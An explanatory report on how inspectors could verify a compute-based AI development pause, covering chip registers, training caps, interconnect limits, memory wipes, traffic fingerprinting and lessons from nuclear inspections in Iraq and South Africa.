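# Verifying an AI development pause: declared sites, hidden computing power and the limits of counting chips

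## What a compute-based pause asks inspectors to prove

A compute-based pause is an agreement to stop or limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence by controlling the hardware it requires. "Compute" means computing power, and here it mostly refers to specialised AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. States that signed would report their chips, and inspectors would check the reports. A state could cheat by lying about what its reported chips were doing or by leaving chips off the report. Inspectors have a decent chance of catching false claims about reported chips, but finding unreported ones is much harder.

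No treaty of this kind was in force in December 2026. The nearest thing to a signed text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, is "morally binding" in President Trump's phrase but has no legal force, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by the count of IFP, a Washington think tank, had asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. On 30 November Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put off the initial training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chief executive still rejects a full pause, which Amodei (2026) calls "both infeasible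 and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They named no one to check compliance and no penalty for a breach, as Diario TI noted in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models in September, and its leaders complained that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down too. This is a small-scale version of the verification problem, involving only a handful of companies that mostly share one government.

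### Why chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and chips, and chips are the easiest of these to monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. A chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, whereas algorithms and datasets are easy to copy. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

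Large clusters of chips use a lot of electricity, but so do steelworks and ordinary data centres. A verifier who tried to account for all of it would have to investigate much of the economy. Algorithms are hard to track because they take up almost no physical space. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on chips for these reasons, and most other proposals also focus on chips.

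### Training, inference and a unit for counting

Training produces a model. Chips adjust billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can do both, which makes a pause considerably harder to verify.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at the precision that developers often use for training, and in practice a large run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. So 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) yield

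10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. The run above could therefore train a model with 500 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, or about one second on one H100 at full speed. The cluster would draw about 14 megawatts, including its servers and cooling, roughly as much as ten thousand American homes.

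Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5, so 4,000 of them equal the 10,000 H100-equivalents in the example cluster. The conversion is rough because it ignores differences in memory and in how fast chips pass data to one another, both of which matter for training.

The same run can use fewer chips if they run for longer. It takes 900,000 chip-days, so a party could complete it with 2,500 chips in about a year or with 100,000 chips in nine days. An inspector who visits the larger cluster once a fortnight could miss the run entirely.

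### Three kinds of pause

The harshest version of a pause switches off every large cluster. It is also the easiest to check, at least at sites the inspectors know about. They need to confirm where the chips are, that the number matches the declaration, and that the machines draw no power and give off no heat. They don't have to examine any models or code. However, this pause also shuts down the AI services people already use.

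A ban on new training still lets clusters run existing models for users, so the verifier has to tell inference from training on chips that can do either. Power use alone is not enough to distinguish them, since both keep the chips busy. Some training also looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and the developer's software strengthens whatever worked, so the chips spend much of their time generating text, just as they would for customers. The verifier therefore needs some information about the work itself, such as the data that chips exchange, or proof that the model in service is the same one from week to week.

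A cap on training size allows new models up to some number of FLOP. The verifier has to measure each run from start to finish and know which earlier models it was built from, because a developer could train up to the limit, save the result and continue under a new name. A cap also becomes less effective over time. As algorithms improve, the same FLOP produce a better model, and as chips improve and multiply, more parties can obtain enough compute to exceed the cap. Baker and colleagues think that holding back a fixed amount of compute or a fixed level of capability indefinitely is probably unworkable. They see slower chip production, and perhaps limits on algorithm experiments that use a lot of compute, as a costly way to make the restrictions last longer.

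"Pacing", the word the employees chose in July, covers a looser set of ideas. IFP would have governments set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and steer a company's chips and staff towards inference or safety work once it crosses one. Amodei (2026) states explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting training. Although pacing is a milder restriction than any of the pauses above, it would demand more of inspectors, because they would have to know what a computation was for.

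### Four tasks

Baker and colleagues published the most systematic breakdown of the inspectors' job in July 2025. The "six layers" of verification in their subtitle are largely independent sets of methods, from security features inside chips to programmes for whistleblowers. They also list what these methods must jointly establish, which they derive from the ways a state could cheat.

A state might describe a computation falsely, so inspectors must confirm that declared uses took place as declared. It might truthfully declare a computation that breaks a rule, so they must test the declared models, data and code for compliance. It might run an undeclared computation in a data centre that inspectors already know about, so they must account for all large-scale use of the chips there. Finally, it might own undeclared chips, so they must show that it has no hidden data centre and no scattered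 collection of chips with similar computing power. If all four conditions hold, the state cannot have committed a large violation, meaning one that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. The scheme does not cover smaller violations.

Baker and colleagues wrote for AI rules in general. Applied to the three kinds of pause, their tasks look like this:

| Task | All large clusters off | No new training | Cap on training size |
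|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm declared uses | The chips are idle | The work is inference, as declared | The run happened as declared |
| Test declared models | Nothing to test | The model in service predates the pause | The model's whole history stays under the cap |
| Account for known data centres | Little to do while the power is off | No training mixed in with the inference | No unlogged runs |
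| Rule out hidden data centres | Needed in full | Needed in full | Needed in full |

The choice of pause changes the work at known sites a great deal, and the bottom row hardly at all.

Experts disagree about how soon inspectors could check known sites without exposing trade secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think it possible within a few years given serious effort. One of their schemes needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a jointly verified data centre where both sides can run checks without leaking information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found a wider range of expert opinion on monitoring built into AI hardware. Some experts thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. Baker and colleagues take a position between these, outlining a possible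 answer to every obstacle they identified but expecting that a determined state could get round the technical methods until much more research is done. In the meantime, they would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

### Correct and complete

Arms inspectors distinguish two properties of a declaration. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. This distinction determines what kind of evidence an inspector can hope for.

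To check that a declaration is correct, inspectors start from the state's own list. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips at a site but has swapped 5 per cent of them for dummies. An inspector who examines 60 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>), and can raise that chance by examining more. Being refused access to a listed room also gives the inspector information. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of violation.

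Even at known data centres, inspectors have to establish that the list of declared jobs is complete. But the amount of unreported work they could miss is limited, because each building holds a certain number of chips and those chips can do only so much work in a month. Inspectors can check whether the declared jobs add up to roughly that amount.

A search for hidden data centres has no list to sample from and no total to reconcile, unless somebody can supply an independent figure for how many chips the state ought to have. (That is the hope behind counting the world's chips.) The inspector has to establish a negative about a whole country. Finding nothing does count as evidence, but how strongly it counts depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a hidden cluster exists, and d the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search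 that turns up nothing, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 20 per cent and a search that works half the time finds nothing, the remaining suspicion is 11 per cent. If the search works nine times in ten, it is about 2 per cent. The detection rate, d, is hard to establish for hidden sites. When inspectors sample declared chips, they set it themselves by choosing how many to examine. For hidden sites they have to estimate it against an opponent who is adapting to the search, and they can learn little from the sites they have found about the ones they missed.

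A rational cheat picks the weakest spot, so the task inspectors do worst limits the whole regime. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in each task concerning known sites but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues would put the regime's overall strength at about 30 per cent. They note that the regime could be stronger than this if cheating at the weakest spot cost too much, and a secret data centre does cost far more than a false log entry. It could also be weaker, because a state could combine small violations, such as a few unlogged chips and a small hidden site, none of them large enough to count alone. They therefore suggest setting the threshold for each task well below the one that matters, perhaps at half.

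Amodei proposes embedding independent evaluators in each AI company with the access of an employee, and calls this the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. It may well be the key step for checking that a company's reports are correct, but the evaluators would learn nothing about a building in another country that no company has admitted to owning.

### Four places where compute can escape a declaration

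The simplest case is undeclared compute, meaning AI chips that a party controls but has not reported. These chips may be in a separate building or in a closed-off part of a data centre that inspectors already visit. Baker and colleagues reasonably treat these as separate problems, since a search for hidden buildings would not find chips inside a known one.

Distributed compute is spread over many sites, each too small to attract attention or meet a reporting threshold. Baker and colleagues count such a collection as a single cluster if one entity controls it, so a rule using their definition would cover it. That leaves open whether inspectors could detect the cluster and whether chips so far apart could train a large model together.

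Compartmented compute belongs to a programme so secret that even the officials who write the declaration may not know about it. If they don't, they can submit an incomplete list and still answer every question about it honestly. Interviews would do little to reveal the omission, because they work by catching people in lies and contradictions.

Third-country compute is located in, or rented from, a state other than the one under inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction to evade checks on where chips are and where they were shipped. Even a thorough search of the renter's own territory would not find this compute. Baker and colleagues would therefore seek commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of AI compute, and would use export controls and energy policy to keep the hardware in cooperative states.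 The four cases can also overlap, since a secret programme could rent chips abroad in small lots.

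## Declared data centres under a draft treaty: switched off, or limited to running existing models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft pause treaty article by article. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that sees superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a technical body runs the inspections. Either of those two governments can veto the body's decisions. The authors call their numbers guesses for negotiators to revise, but the numbers are specific enough to work out what inspectors at a declared site would have to do, and how quickly.

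### Training caps and the 16-chip rule

The draft sorts training runs by their total compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer reports it in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs the consent of American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
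| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The technical body may grant exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars. The main cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues want a low cap because training methods keep improving. By the estimate they use, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so after two years a training run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute today. For the same reason, they would also restrict research into better training methods.

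A second rule requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be housed in a declared facility and monitored. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, are connected by links totalling more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job over any network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

Each state has 120 days from the treaty's start to gather its covered clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their machines into a bigger facility and use them remotely,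 as cloud customers do.

The number 16 comes from a calculation about time. The H100 speed used earlier, about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, is for 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half of peak speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver

16 × 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second.

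At that rate the cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> cap. If it used 16-bit numbers and ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, as in the earlier 10,000-chip example, reaching the cap would take about five years. An undeclared cluster at the limit could therefore break the main rule, but only slowly. The cap on further training of old models gives much less protection, because on the paper's assumptions sixteen chips would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about ten weeks.

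A cluster of 10,000 H100s at a declared site would pass the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cap in under three days, too fast for occasional visits to catch. The draft treaty requires continuous verification at these sites.

### Switching the chips off

Where inspectors cannot tell permitted from prohibited use, the draft requires the operator to power the chips down and inspectors to keep verifying that they stay off. Its drafters expect this fallback to matter at first, because they think today's remote monitoring has security holes that a chip owner could exploit.

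The draft treaty leaves the procedure for verifying a shutdown to later annexes, but the tools are familiar from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would first compare the serial numbers in the racks with the register and open a random sample of servers to check that the chips inside are real. They would then cut the power and fit the switches and racks with numbered seals that show any tampering. Cameras would cover the rooms and loading doors, and meters would record the power on every line into the building, including those from backup generators. Inspectors would return unannounced to check the seals and count the chips again. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses such methods on a large scale, with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals.

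A broken seal shows that someone has touched a rack, but inspectors see it only at their next visit, and a large cluster can break the cap in three days. Live signals from the meters and cameras have to cover the time between visits. At a site that should be switched off, a meter can easily detect a restart. The example cluster draws 14 megawatts when it runs, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, so restarting just sixteen chips would raise the reading by about 22 kilowatts from a level close to zero.

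After these checks, an inspector could certify, for example, that 10,000 identified chips were in the building, without power, from 1 March to 1 June. That is a strong finding, but it covers only the chips on the register. A finished model is a file, so staff could have copied it to another computer before the shutdown. Researchers can also keep designing better training methods on paper or on small machines. The chips still work, so if the state expelled the inspectors, it could restart the site quickly. By contrast, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country starting with no chips and no chip industry might need a decade or more to build what it needed.

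The authors want people to keep today's AI applications, so most of their scheme concerns sites that stay on.

### What a power meter can tell about a running site

Electricity use is far less useful for detecting hidden work once the chips are busy with permitted work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest hidden computation that a record of power use cannot exclude, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case result was 1.16, which is more than the machine's entire declared capacity, so the record could not rule out any amount of hidden work. A cheating schedule designed to use the same energy as the declared work could hide computation equal to at least 0.41 of declared capacity.

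The result was much better when the verifier could rerun the declared work under the conditions observed at the site. Under the tightest restrictions Kimpson and colleagues considered, the hidden share fell to 5.9%. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, that is still 590 chips, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven weeks. A power meter can therefore only supplement other checks on a running site.

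### Narrowing the links between racks

Large-scale training requires chips to exchange data with one another. In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and computes a gradient, which is a list of proposed changes to all the parameters. The groups then average their gradients before the next step so that their copies stay the same. Groups that serve users have no gradients to average, so each can take in text and send out text independently of the others.

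Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the size of the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes, and each group has to send one and receive one roughly every ten seconds. That makes about 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering users at full speed exchanges about 1.4 megabytes a second. If inspectors capped each group's link at 1 megabyte a second, the limit that the two researchers propose for their own small setup, sending a single gradient would take more than two weeks. (A busy group of 72 chips would need a slightly higher cap.)

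They also tried the idea on real hardware, though only on two servers with two A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, and text inference about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of 700 kilobytes. They then trained with DiLoCo, a low-communication method, with the servers exchanging updates only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, but every exchange still produced an easily spotted burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

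This is the cheapest of the inference-only checks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the software would take a couple of person-weeks, and inspectors would see how much data moves but not what it contains. But their version runs on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". Against a state, inspectors would want to limit traffic physically by removing the fast cables that connect racks for training and putting a limiter they control on the slower network that remains. The operator would then have to rearrange its software to keep each user's request within one rack or a small set of racks. Loading a new model would also exceed the limit, so inspectors would have to allow occasional exceptions or run the loading themselves.

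The method also depends on how developers train models today. A link limit does not restrict training that fits inside one rack. It is also unclear how well it would slow reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both questions open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become so similar that rules can no longer rely on the distinction between them.

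Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* sets a more modest goal. The startup's design divides a data centre into "pods" of limited size and throttles traffic into and out of them. The aim is to make it unaffordable, though not impossible, to train a new model ten or more times the size of today's largest.

### Wiping the memory

Even behind a narrow link, a rack could train by itself for weeks and accumulate changes to its copy of the model. In a memory wipe, the operator erases those changes by overwriting everything the rack has stored and reloading a model that inspectors have approved. Proving that the operator overwrote everything is difficult on machines that the inspectors do not trust.

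Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to check that a machine's memory has been erased, called a proof of secure erasure. Inspectors send the machine a short random seed. The machine uses it to calculate a very long set of numbers, most of which depend on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them. The inspectors then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that stored the numbers can look them up in time. If it kept other data in that space, it has to recalculate the missing number, and the calculation is designed to take too long. The machine must fill all its memory at once, because an operator who wiped one part after another could keep moving the forbidden data around.

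Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, ran the full procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, where it erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could do the calculations, and scaled the result up to one tray of a GB200 system, a newer Nvidia product. Wiping the working memory of a tray would take about 43 minutes. (The firm had first published shorter times, then found that it had dropped part of the security requirement and corrected them.)

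Disks are the bottleneck. The firm's test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged 160, because it slowed sharply once its fast cache was full. One terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes, so a system with 15 terabytes would need about 24 hours.

A 43-minute wipe every day takes up 3 per cent of the operator's machine time. A 24-hour wipe once a week would take up 14 per cent and still leave a rack six days between wipes to make progress. The obvious remedy is to keep the disks outside the racks, and Amodo Design plans to study such layouts. It also has to deal with smaller pockets of memory, such as those in network switches, and with the memory that the wiping program itself occupies.

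Wipes are most useful when combined with limits on link speed. At 1 megabyte a second, a rack can send at most 86 gigabytes between daily wipes, or about 6 per cent of one DeepSeek-R1 gradient. Compression would let an operator fit more of the gradient into those 86 gigabytes, so the real margin is narrower.

### Recording the traffic and recomputing a sample

Link limits and wipes restrict what the chips can do. A recording system instead lets the operator run them at full speed while inspectors collect evidence to test afterwards.

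*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device for this purpose. Taps on the data centre's cables copy everything that goes in or out. The device turns each stretch of traffic into a timestamped hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the requests and answers behind them. If these don't match the fingerprints, the operator has changed or lost its records. Otherwise, a separate computer runs the declared model on the same requests and checks that it gives the same answers. The operator cannot prepare for the test because it commits to the whole record before it learns which parts the inspectors will choose.

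A small sample goes a long way. Suppose the 10,000 H100s serve a model with 500 billion parameters. At 40 per cent of peak speed they can produce about 346 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day. The inspectors recheck one answer in 100,000, or about 3,500 a day. The operator secretly diverts 0.1 per cent of the cluster to training and files the traffic as ordinary answers, which makes about 346,000 false records a day. The chance that the sample misses every one of them is

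(1 − 1/100,000)<sup>346,000</sup> ≈ 3 per cent.

The inspectors have a 97 per cent chance of catching the operator on the first day. By then the hidden training amounts to about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and at that pace the operator would need eight years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> cap. The separate computer used for the recomputation would need the capacity of only one H100, even if it were ten times less efficient than the cluster.

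The example assumes that the taps cover every cable, that recomputation reliably exposes a false answer, and that each record stands for a limited amount of computing. If an operator could file a week of training as one long answer, inspectors would learn nothing from counting records. Recomputing a genuine answer must also give the same result. AI chips can give slightly different results when they add up the same numbers in a different order, so the operator has to fix the order or log enough detail to reproduce it, which slows the computation somewhat.

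A harder problem is who supplies the computer that does the rechecking. If the inspectors supply it, they can see exactly which program it runs, but the operator has to give it trade secrets and users' conversations. Strict limits on data leaving the room protect the model, since copying out a trillion parameters of one byte each at one kilobit a second would take about 250 years. But they might not protect a clever training technique, which might fit on a page. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that both sides supply computers, which cross-check each other's results and release them only in a controlled form.

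### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography might remove the need for a trusted computer. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information. The operator would commit to a model by publishing its fingerprint, and later prove that a given output came from that model while keeping its parameters secret.

In small experiments, producing a proof has taken over a million times as long as the computation it covers, so an operator could realistically prove only a small sample of its work. If the operator of the example cluster set aside 0.1 per cent of its chips for this, it could prove about one token in a billion, or 350 tokens a day. If it diverted 0.1 per cent of its work to training, inspectors would still have a 95 per cent chance of detecting this after about nine days.

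That estimate could be far too optimistic. Each token depends on all the text before it, and if the proof has to cover that text as well, it may require thousands of times more computation. Programmers can also make mistakes when translating a computation into the form the proof requires, and such mistakes have allowed false statements to pass in other systems. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) acknowledge the common view that such proofs are impractical for the largest models, but argue that this can change.

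Proofs and recomputation can show that a program turned a certain input into a certain output, but not that the program was inference, so an operator that keeps its code secret could be running something else. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026) suggests a test that doesn't require reading the code. A workload is compartmentalised if it splits into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Inference has this form because anyone with a frozen copy of the model can reproduce an answer from the user's text alone, and even a million tokens take up only about 2 megabytes.

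Training does not split up this way, because each step builds on all the steps before it. A model with a trillion parameters carries ten terabytes or more from one step to the next, about five million times as much data as the longest request. To run the test, the operator commits to a frozen copy of its model and software and divides its recorded traffic into pieces. The inspectors choose some pieces at random, and the operator must reproduce the output of each from the frozen copy and the small input, within the agreed amount of computing. If the racks had been used for training in the meantime, the recorded outputs would depend on changes that the frozen copy lacks, and the reproduced outputs would not match them.

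Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass the test while carrying out a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to fool it. If they are right, the operator can do the rechecking on its own hardware, and inspectors never have to see its secrets. The argument is still theoretical, and the limits on input and computing have to be loose enough to allow the longest legitimate requests.

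### How ready the checks are

By late 2026, engineers had moved from proposals to prototypes. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of H200s. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo Design has also built link limits into individual server trays with dedicated network hardware. Amodo Design reports that Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. The field is small but growing, and a workshop in May drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

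*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates removing or throttling the links between racks as feasible within a year, recomputation as probably feasible, and memory wipes as probably impractical. That ranking fits the test results. Link limits need little new technology, while a wipe that takes a day because of slow disks is hard to schedule in a working data centre. But the tests used only one rack and four A100s, conditions very different from those at a site with tens of thousands of chips and an operator that has a government's resources.

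Security features inside the chips would make much of this easier, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years and knew of no significant progress. If a pause began before the checks were ready, their treaty would require many sites to be switched off. Military and intelligence sites would give foreign inspectors less physical access and so rely more than other sites on automated monitoring, the least mature technology.

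The draft permits inference based on a judgement, as of August 2025, that running existing models could not do much to help build stronger ones. If models can do a large share of AI research, a site that passes every test for inference could still speed up development of the next generation.

### How much slowing is enough

None of these checks has to stop training completely. How strict they need to be depends on how much compute lies outside the declared sites. Suppose that this unmonitored share is 0.1 per cent of the world's total, the optimistic end of a range in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. If the checks slow training at declared sites by a factor S, the world's remaining capacity for training, as a fraction of what it was, is

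0.999 / S + 0.001.

| Slowdown at declared sites | Training capacity left in the world |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10.1% |
| 100-fold | 1.1% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.20% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.11% |
| Complete stop | 0.10% |

Going from a 100-fold to a 1,000-fold slowdown removes more than four-fifths of the remaining capacity. Even a perfect check could then at most halve what is left, because unmonitored chips account for the other half. At that point, inspectors could reasonably accept slightly imperfect checks if these cost less or expose fewer secrets.

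The figure of 1,000 assumes that 0.1 per cent of the world's compute is unmonitored. Stricter checks stop helping much at a slowdown of roughly one divided by the unmonitored share, so if that share were 1 per cent, they would stop helping much at about 100-fold. The threshold would also be about 100-fold for a single state that owned a tenth of the world's compute and all of the unmonitored 0.1 per cent, because the hidden chips would make up 1 per cent of its stock. The formula adds monitored and unmonitored compute together, although the two can complement each other. It also doesn't show whether the remaining 0.2 per cent is little enough, which depends on how quickly training methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, that capacity would be equivalent to 1.8 per cent after two years.

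## What inspectors could conclude about weapons declarations in Iraq, South Africa and Syria

The unmonitored share in that formula is an assumption. To replace it with a measured figure, inspectors would have to test whether a state had declared all its chips, which nobody has tried yet. Inspectors have tested whether declarations of nuclear and chemical weapons were complete. They ended fairly confident that South Africa's was, but they knew for more than eleven years that Syria's was not and could not find what was missing.

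### Iraq: a secret programme at an inspected site

Before 1991 Iraq was under comprehensive safeguards, which oblige a state to declare all its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. In practice, inspectors measured the material at declared places and compared it with the state's accounts. Richard Hooper, who later managed the reform of this system, wrote in a 2003 article for the IAEA that inspectors had tacitly assumed a state's first report was complete.

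Part of Iraq's secret programme ran at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad where the reactor fuel was already under safeguards. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists studied weapon design and separated about five grams of plutonium, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of inspection reports by the Federation of American Scientists. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that nearly all their work on enriching uranium by chemical means took place there too. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs.) They also told the IAEA that soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990 they had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from the safeguarded fuel. Iraq had declared that fuel correctly but still planned to use it in a weapon.

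After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its whole nuclear programme and gave inspectors very broad search rights. Iraq's first declaration, on 27 April, covered only 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, one uranium-processing plant and the nuclear material it had reported before the war. It left out the large enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat and the weapons plant at Al Atheer.

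Iraqi staff had buried the enrichment equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites by convoy. When guards kept the second inspection team out of a military camp, the inspectors photographed trucks leaving by the back entrance, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Iraq issued a longer declaration on 7 July but still denied any work on weapons. In September and October two further teams obtained a large cache of documents. Iraqi officials took most of it back for about six hours and removed the papers on weapon design, but the inspectors kept enough to prove what Al Atheer was for, which Iraq admitted on 21 October.

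By November 1992 the inspectors had destroyed or removed most of what they would ever find, but Iraq continued to hide smaller parts of its work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and on the bomb's explosive package. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, left the country. According to FAS, the government then released a considerable amount of information that four years of intrusive inspections had not uncovered.

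### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded to the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme with reforms that led in May 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. As Hooper described it for the IAEA, a state that accepts the protocol reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, on related research, and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, which makes it much harder to hide work at a declared site, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha. They can also take environmental samples outside declared locations.

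Analysts use all this to evaluate the state as a whole. They check, for example, whether the equipment a country imports fits its declared programme. They also compare its reports with satellite images, scientific papers and information from other governments, and examine every plausible way it could obtain material for a bomb. Contradictions lead to questions and follow-up.

The process is slow even with willing states. In 2026 the IAEA had drawn its "broader conclusion", which covers undeclared as well as declared material, for 75 states, according to an EU statement (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 states with the protocol in force. For states without the protocol, Hooper wrote, the agency reaches no formal conclusion about whether declarations are complete. A pause treaty that admitted inspectors only to the halls on the chip register would leave them in the same position as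 IAEA inspectors in 1990.

### South Africa: working back through the records

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its first inventory on 30 October. Between 1978 and 1989 it had made highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, in a pilot plant. A larger plant made fuel for power stations. In November the agency appointed a team to check whether the inventory included everything these plants had produced.

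The team began with a balance of uranium-235. Enrichment does not create this isotope. It only concentrates it in one stream of uranium at the expense of another, so over the life of a plant

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

If the right-hand side comes out too small, somebody may have taken product away or measured badly. Bad measurement is a serious possibility because there is so much depleted uranium left over. In 250 tonnes of it, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured concentration amounts to 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the quantity the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. South Africa's plant managers had thought the leftovers nearly worthless and had no formal programme for checking their measurements. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported that the team's balances showed an "apparent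 discrepancy" at both plants, but did not give its size.

The team therefore also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made, using the plant's electricity consumption since 1980 and logs of which parts had been running and when, including a break in production of almost two years. South Africa had at first offered only the pilot plant's operating records, but the team said these were not enough and obtained the accounts and electricity data as well. The team was also lucky that many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, since safeguards agreements require states to keep them for only five years. It compared records that staff had kept for different purposes and tested samples of the uranium, so a forger would have had to make fifteen years of records consistent with the uranium in storage.

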